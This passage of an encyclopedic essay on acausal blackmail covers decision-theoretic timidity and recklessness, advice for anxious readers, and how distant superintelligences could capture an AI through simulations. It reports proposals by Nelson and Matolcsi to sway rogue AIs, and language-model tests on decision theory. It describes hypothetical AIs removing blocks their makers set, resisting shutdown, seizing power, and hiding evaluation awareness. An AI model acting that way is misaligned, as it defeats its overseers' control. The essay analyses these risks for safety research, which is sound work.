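Capping the badness of outcomes avoids recklessness by making a theory timid. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially hard to accept for harms, because an additional year of bad life doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many. Someone who used the limit of 10^12 days would hardly care whether a disaster already at that limit doubled in size. Under timid theories, today's best choice can also depend on events in remote places and times that nobody can influence.

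Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness conflicts with plausible rules about when one gamble is better than another, and that a reckless agent would prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite benefit. Being unsure which theory is right doesn't easily prevent recklessness, because if people weigh theories by expected value, even slight confidence in a reckless theory can make their choices reckless. Beckstead and Thomas leave the third option mostly to other writers, but they aren't inclined to accept it.

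For the person in the example, though, recklessness doesn't clearly favour complying. Suppose there is a 10^−28 probability that someone will punish compliance with harm equal to 10^36 lost days. The expected harm from complying is then 100 million lost days, compared with 100 from refusing. An even less likely punishment for refusing would reverse the answer again if the harm were large enough. Without a limit on harm or a principled way to assign the probabilities, the person would change their decision each time they imagined a sufficiently larger punishment for it.

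A timid person has no reason to give in to a sufficiently improbable threat, and a reckless person has no stable reason to obey one threatener rather than its rivals. Either can therefore refuse without first solving the philosophical problem, which remains open.

### Frightened newcomers

No argument about acausal blackmail reduces the probability of a threat to zero, so someone who multiplies the remaining probability by an unlimited harm can always find a reason to keep worrying. Raemon describes this pattern among frightened newcomers to LessWrong. When other users explain why a newcomer needn't worry, the newcomer asks about an edge case that the explanation didn't cover. After each answer, the newcomer still wonders whether they have misunderstood something that leaves them vulnerable.

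Raemon suspects that many of these people are in an anxiety loop that gets stronger the more they think about the threat. When a moderator raised this possibility with Sisyphus, he or she admitted to partly fitting the description but still wanted concrete arguments. Reassurance can also backfire. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, who had been thinking about the subject for about ten months, found Critch's account a little more frightening than what came before because it relied on ordinary reasoning instead of difficult simulations.

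Raemon asks distressed readers to consider why they are thinking about the subject. They may be responding sensibly to an important question, or they may just find it interesting. But they may also be caught in a spiral of fear that no longer has much to do with finding the answer, or they may already have been anxious for another reason and attached that anxiety to the idea. He thinks one of the last two explanations is more likely for people in distress, although he admits that it is hard for them to tell. Another commenter objected that worried readers would resent being told to move on without an argument that settles the question.

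He mostly suggests sleep, exercise, decent food, time with friends and something else interesting to think about. For someone who finds exercise difficult, he suggests starting with a ten-minute walk. He recommends talking to a therapist, and seeing a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. He guesses offhand that anxiety or depression needing medical help plays a part in more than 30% of cases lasting over a month. A commenter adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to help with anxiety about it.

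Raemon also suggests asking a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, preferably in person. Setting a limit makes it easier for the friend to agree. The aim is to understand the idea well enough to move on, without having to answer every objection. He calls all of this advice his first guesses, because he hasn't seen anyone go from really worried to not worried and doesn't know what usually works.

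## AI systems as targets

Much of people's protection against distant threateners comes from human limits. People can't simulate a superintelligence, so they can't tell a real threat from a bluff, and nobody can easily copy them. An advanced AI may lack some of this protection, as Yudkowsky allowed in his 2014 explanation.

### What changes when the target is a program

The no-cloning theorem might prevent an exact copy of a brain, but it does not apply to computer files. A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and the model's input text can run it again and get the same answer, as long as they also repeat its random choices. A predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem would then need only a copy of the file. A future AI that found an old model's weights on a server could question that model as often as it liked.

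An alien beyond the cosmic horizon or in another quantum branch has no copy of the model's weights. The weights depend on what people happened to write and on the random numbers that started the training, and a large model's weights fill hundreds of billions of bits. About 290 unpredictable bits are enough to make a search by the whole observable universe fail, so the alien can't guess a particular model any more than it can guess a particular person.

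A threatener could still simulate AIs of a similar kind, and these may be more alike than people are. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that AI agents often run on the same underlying model, and that even models from different companies tend to make similar errors. The more alike AIs are, the more a threatener can learn about the real ones from the simulated ones.

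Simulating an AI may also take very little computation. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word it generates, so 10,000 words of reasoning take about 2 × 10^15 operations. An hour of human thought takes 18,000 times as many operations, based on Bostrom's estimate for the brain. An AI's surroundings are also easier to fake, because many AI systems receive information about the world only as text.

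The last difference is that an advanced AI might model other agents well. An AI that could work out a distant superintelligence's policy would respond differently to a real threat than to a bluff, so the threatener might do better by making a real threat. Such an AI could still refuse to respond to threats, but refusing doesn't protect it from every kind of manipulation.

### Changing an AI's most probable environment

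Some proposed AI designs refer to the causes of what the AI observes. In one, called "do what I mean", the AI identifies the people typing its instructions, models them, and tries to do what they really wanted. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* presents Yudkowsky's argument that a distant superintelligence could exploit such designs.

Suppose the superintelligence simulates many AIs that can't tell whether they are the one on Earth. If the AI on Earth realises this, it may conclude that it is probably simulated too, and that the keystrokes it receives most likely come from a program the superintelligence controls. An AI that wants to serve whoever is behind the keystrokes would then start trying to serve the superintelligence.

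This differs from blackmail because nobody has to threaten anyone. The AI's goal stays the same, and it pursues that goal faithfully, but it now has a different idea of whom the goal refers to. A policy of ignoring threats would therefore give it no protection. Yudkowsky expects the manipulation to work by default if three conditions hold:

1. The AI reasons about the causes of its observations as a physical system that could be located in many different places.
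2. It thinks that distant superintelligences are likely to use logical decision theories, and that they care what happens in our part of the universe.
3. Its goals are of a kind that a change in its beliefs about its surroundings can redirect.

Yudkowsky points out that the AI's own model of the superintelligence causes the immediate harm. The superintelligence itself never interacts with the AI. If the superintelligence uses a logical decision theory, it can treat its choices as linked to the AI's predictions about them. The AI predicts that the superintelligence will therefore run the simulations, and changes its beliefs accordingly. An AI that never thought about distant superintelligences would be unaffected, no matter how many copies of it they ran.

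The superintelligence could gain a lot, because an AI that takes over its region of space could eventually direct everything that signals sent from there can reach. The simulations would take far fewer resources than that. As with ordinary acausal blackmail, the superintelligence would prefer the AI to believe in the simulations without anyone having to run them.

None of the three conditions requires the AI to use a logical decision theory. An AI that uses only causal decision theory could go wrong in the same way, since it might be mistaken about which computer it is running on.

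Rival superintelligences would complicate the manipulation, as they complicate threats. The AI on Earth can't receive a message from any of them, and neither can its copies if they are to have the same experiences. Even an AI that was sure it was in a simulation would have to guess who was running it and why. How much this protects the AI from manipulation depends on its design. If it weighs the wishes of every possible simulator by their probability, opposed wishes might cancel out, and the AI would then follow the wishes of its real programmers. If it obeys only the most probable simulator, a single superintelligence could manipulate it by running more copies than its rivals.

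### Nelson's deterrent

The idea of influencing an AI through simulations first appeared as a way to protect people. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* and other blog posts, Rolf Nelson (2007) asked how people could persuade a rogue AI to let them live when they had no power over it. He suggested convincing the AI that it might be in a simulation controlled by a powerful friend of humanity, who would reward it for kindness and punish it for cruelty. He admitted that no human would accept such an argument, but thought an AI might.

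Nelson later found that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004, with a human villain, Dr. Evil, in place of the AI. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but wasn't entirely comfortable with this. Nelson doubted that Elga himself would give in.

In an example from one of Nelson's posts, Alice would build a safe AI and Bob would build a rogue one by mistake, but nobody can tell which person is which. They toss a coin to decide who goes ahead. Alice promises that if she wins, her AI will simulate the rogue exactly as if Bob had won, and will reward it in the simulation only if it leaves people reasonably free. The rogue has the same experiences in both cases, so it can't tell who won.

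Suppose that the rogue gets 1 for taking over without regard for people if it is real, and nothing for doing so if it is simulated. Sparing people gives it 0.999 in either case. If s is the probability that it is simulated, it does better by sparing them if

0.999 > 1 − s, which means s > 0.001.

Nelson's rogue is a version of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every program that could explain its observations and halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. Since 0.001 is about 2^−10, the explanation in which Alice won can be nearly ten bits longer than the other and still deter the rogue. Nelson thought the two explanations would differ mainly in how they located the AI, perhaps as the first powerful AI built or as the second.

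The example works only if the rogue can predict what Alice's AI will do. Nelson's version of AIXI treats anything it can't compute as worth nothing, so it would ignore a simulation run by an AI too complicated for it to follow. Nelson thought the plan had a small chance of success, but that the stakes might make it worth trying.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later discussed the idea briefly under the name "anthropic capture", as *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* mentions. Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about which observer one is, and an AI is captured if the belief that it may be simulated controls its behaviour. Nelson wanted humanity's friends to capture AIs this way, whereas in Yudkowsky's argument a distant superintelligence captures an AI that people built to be safe.

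Nelson also listed reasons why his deterrent might fail. The rogue AI's makers might have programmed it to assume that its world is real, or the AI might have evolved that assumption because it was useful. Its goals might concern only things outside any simulation, or its main goal might be to avoid being manipulated by rewards or punishments. Any of these traits would weaken Nelson's deterrent, but might also help protect a safe AI from distant superintelligences.

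### Whether certainty about being simulated is a mistake

Arbital credits Christiano with identifying the danger as a security problem. In comments there, he declined to have it named after him, partly because he thought others had seen it earlier. He also explained why he was less worried than Yudkowsky, and distinguished two cases by how sure the AI is that it is in a simulation.

In the weak case, the AI makes only a few mistakes because of this belief, and people can limit the damage by correcting each one. A distant superintelligence can't press the switch mentioned in Yudkowsky's own article, which acts directly on the AI's senses. Christiano still regarded the weak case as difficult, because every prediction system in the AI could make the same mistake at once and keep making it until a human stepped in. Engineers would have to build the AI so that a few errors couldn't do serious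 harm, but he thought they would need to meet a similar requirement anyway, for much more ordinary reasons.

In the strong case, the AI is about 99.999% sure that it is simulated and might make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano called this a failure of learning. An AI that has wrongly expected a hundred times to find itself in a simulation should have learned by then that it isn't in one.

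Whether it learns this depends on how it assigns probabilities. Suppose that every morning a distant superintelligence starts 99,999 new copies of the AI, with its memories, and shows them that evening that their surroundings are fake. An AI that gives the same probability to being any of the observers it can't tell apart will be 99.999% confident that it will be shown this. The original on Earth will be wrong, and the next morning it will make the same prediction for the same reason. Christiano considers this way of counting observers a critical failure of learning.

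AIXI doesn't have to reason like this, because it weights many methods of prediction by their record. Suppose the shortest program that rejects the simulation argument is 50 bits longer than the shortest one that accepts it. AIXI initially gives the longer program about 10^15 times less weight. But each evening when nothing unusual happens, the longer program's relative weight grows by a factor of about 100,000, because the shorter program gave that outcome a probability of only 0.001%. After three evenings the longer program has almost as much weight as the shorter one, and after four it has about 90,000 times as much. Christiano also doubted that existing learning methods would accept the simulation argument with extreme confidence.

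Yudkowsky asked whether an AI's belief that distant superintelligences are running millions of simulations of it is really an error. If the AI would change its behaviour only when it correctly predicted those simulations, the superintelligences would have a reason to run them, and simulating an early AI would take hardly any of their resources. The belief would then be accurate, so a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove it.

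Both points can be right. If the copies exist, most of the AIs that believe they are simulated are correct, but the one on Earth is mistaken, and its makers need that one to behave well. Christiano replies that calling such beliefs true or false already assumes too much. An AI that learns from its record on Earth would serve its makers better than one that gives accurate odds across all its copies.

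Learning from experience works less well against a superintelligence that waits. If the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones only at one decisive moment, the AI has no earlier failures to learn from. It may make only one mistake, which is Christiano's weak case, and the outcome depends on whether people can still correct it afterwards.

Christiano did not think the subject deserved much attention yet. He sympathized with AI researchers who considered it a distraction, at least until they had solved more ordinary problems.

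### An AI that does not think about aliens

Since the harm comes from the AI's own model of a distant superintelligence, Yudkowsky's main proposal is to prevent the AI from making one. Arbital suggests that the first advanced AIs should not think about aliens at all, unless those AIs are meant to act independently on a very large scale. No known task for a more limited AI requires thinking about aliens. The rule would also guard against other dangers, such as an AI simulating a hostile mind in so much detail that the simulated mind finds a way to take control.

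The rule would be hard to build in. A capable AI would naturally wonder about aliens, for example if someone asked why humans have never found any. Its designers would have to stop it from pursuing the question even when an answer would help with its work. Christiano thought it futile to keep sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that humans can already imagine, and preferred designs in which considering them does no harm.

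In a related comment on Arbital, a reader argued that an AI with enough computing power to simulate a hostile mind will probably also be thinking about how to think. It would then mainly need an accurate sense of which thoughts it can handle safely, which its designers have to give it anyway. The reply was that an AI might be intelligent enough to be dangerous while its goals kept it from using most of that intelligence. A smaller mind inside it without that restraint could then be a serious threat.

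*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that the exclusion wouldn't last. It imagines an AI built for one small task, making two strawberries identical cell by cell. The AI reads a science-fiction story in which hackers suspect that a mysterious criminal is sending messages from outside the Earth. It begins to wonder how it can be sure who made it, and notices that its thoughts stop whenever it tries to relate distant superintelligences to its values. Its makers probably put this block there to protect it, but an alien pretending to be them could have done so instead. The AI feels obliged to remove the block to find out, and then has to work out its own defences.

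The author proposes instead giving the AI a well-designed resistance to such manipulation from the start, so that it has no reason to undo its makers' work. The author has no idea how to do this, and admits that the argument rests on a single scenario with obvious objections. One is that the AI removes the block because it suspects aliens, a suspicion that a more thorough block would have prevented. The scenario is therefore a good warning against partial exclusions, but it can't show that exclusion is harder than an alternative nobody knows how to build.

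### Paying AIs to spare humanity

Matolcsi wants to use an AI's uncertainty about simulations to benefit humanity, as Nelson did, but with rewards instead of punishments. In his proposal, future humans offer a simulated AI up to ten planets. To earn all ten, the AI has to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, and then rewrite itself so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

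If sparing people costs a real AI one planet and earns a simulated one ten, then an AI that wants as many planets as possible should spare them if

10 × s > 1 × (1 − s), which means s > 1/11,

or about 9%. Matolcsi recognises that the true cost may be higher, because leaving the Earth alone could delay the AI's expansion into space. He puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources, and thinks that future humans could offer a ten-millionth. The ratio is again ten to one, so the threshold stays at 9%. Soares's discount for unlikely branches could make the payment worth far less.

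Matolcsi denies that this is a threat. An AI that refuses gets no planets, but the humans would still try to give it a comfortable retirement on a server. He expects most AIs would be glad that their simulated versions existed at all. He rejects punishing AIs for refusing, mainly because he thinks it is wrong to deliberately act against another agent's values. He adds that a smart AI might ignore such threats anyway.

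Matolcsi's argument works well for an AI that wants paperclips, which loses nothing if the simulators do nothing for it. It is less convincing for an AI that cares only about its own survival. In that version, an AI that hands power to a successor with human values is certain to survive, one that only spares people has a 50% chance, and one that does neither has at most a 25% chance. He says such an AI would have a strong motive to avoid being shut down. He could answer that it owes its existence to the simulators, but the pressure on it still comes from the harm they would do if it refused.

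Matolcsi also lists ways the scheme could fail. An AI may refuse to take simulations seriously, and one rushing to seize power may kill many people before it considers any bargain. There may also be so many possible simulators with different aims that the AI ignores them all. He thinks this last problem is unlikely, because human descendants would have an unusually good reason to simulate this period of history.

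Whatever makes an AI open to Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for sparing people also makes it easier for a hostile superintelligence to manipulate. An AI that has learned not to believe in simulations, as Christiano hopes, would be harder for aliens to capture, but the offer would give it no reason to spare anyone. Developers who expect to build a safe AI should want it to resist both hostile manipulation and Matolcsi's offer, which is meant for cases where developers fail to build one.

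### After advanced AI exists

Wei Dai agrees with Yudkowsky that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work today. But he is fairly worried about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it shares human values, because the usual argument for dismissing extortion relies on human ignorance and would no longer apply.

He thinks a full understanding of the problem requires philosophical progress that humans probably won't make soon without help from a superintelligence. He therefore wants AIs whose philosophical ability keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' mistakes instead of deferring. Otherwise, an obedient AI could give a frightened person the means to act on a bad argument about a distant threatener.

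### Tests of language models

Researchers have started to test how language models reason about choices that involve predictors and copies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a set of questions that Oesterheld and others published in 2024. Some ask what a particular decision theory would recommend, and others ask what the model itself would choose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 confirms an earlier finding that models that understand the theories better tend to agree more with evidential decision theory. Letting a model reason for longer increased both its understanding and its agreement with that theory.

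Evidential and functional decision theory give the same answer to most of these questions, so Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's reasoning. In 102 answers, the model explicitly considered what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that this matched the evidential answer, and it chose that answer every time. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory gave the same answer as causal decision theory instead, and it chose that answer in ten.

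In one answer, Mythos 5 considered a letter from a perfect predictor asking for $100 million, where a scandal would cost $150 million. The case has the same structure as the termite letter, and the model rejected the evidential argument for paying. Anthropic cautions that the model may have answered this way partly because it recognised a test. The case also provides little evidence about threats, for the same reasons as the termite letter.

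Training can push a model in the other direction. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself during reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a better score. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and its partner lost 1. The experimenters took 16 answers to the same prompt and scored each by its average result against the other 15.

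If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors, and scores

(7 × 1 − 8 × 1) / 15 ≈ −0.07.

Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven other defectors, and scores

(8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07.

Defectors score higher whenever the group is divided, so training favours defection, even though 16 cooperators would score 1 each and 16 defectors would score 0. After 70 rounds of training on 32 prompts, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On 130 questions from Oesterheld's set, 24 of its answers changed from the evential choice to the causal one, and two changed the other way. The experimenters stress that they chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to produce, and that developers might easily reverse it with other training.

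Kundu and colleagues tested whether models cooperate more when they learn that the other player is like them. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma with a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and collected ten answers for each score. With no score, every recent model defected nearly every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change had occurred by 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at a score of 80%, but never cooperated at 100%.

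The models often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. In the game that Kimi played, cooperating at a similarity of b would then earn b − (1 − b) points on average and defecting would earn nothing, so cooperation is better when b is above 50%. However, some models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. An AI that accepts such weak evidence of a connection with another agent could be easy to mislead about its connection with a distant one.

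These experiments differ greatly from acausal blackmail. The model reads a short description of the other player and the payoffs, whereas the target of acausal blackmail has to infer both. The prisoner's dilemma also gives both players the same moves, so each can consider what happens if both make the same choice. A threatener and its target have different moves, so neither can reason this way without a further theory of how their choices are linked.

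The tests also don't measure how readily a model concludes that it is being simulated, which matters most for Yudkowsky's argument about an AI's surroundings. The nearest evidence is about ordinary tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being evaluated and doesn't always mention it. Developers do run models in artificial settings, so a model that suspects it is in one is often right. This makes Christiano's remedy harder to apply, because a model that has spent much of its training in such settings has no long record of suspecting them wrongly.
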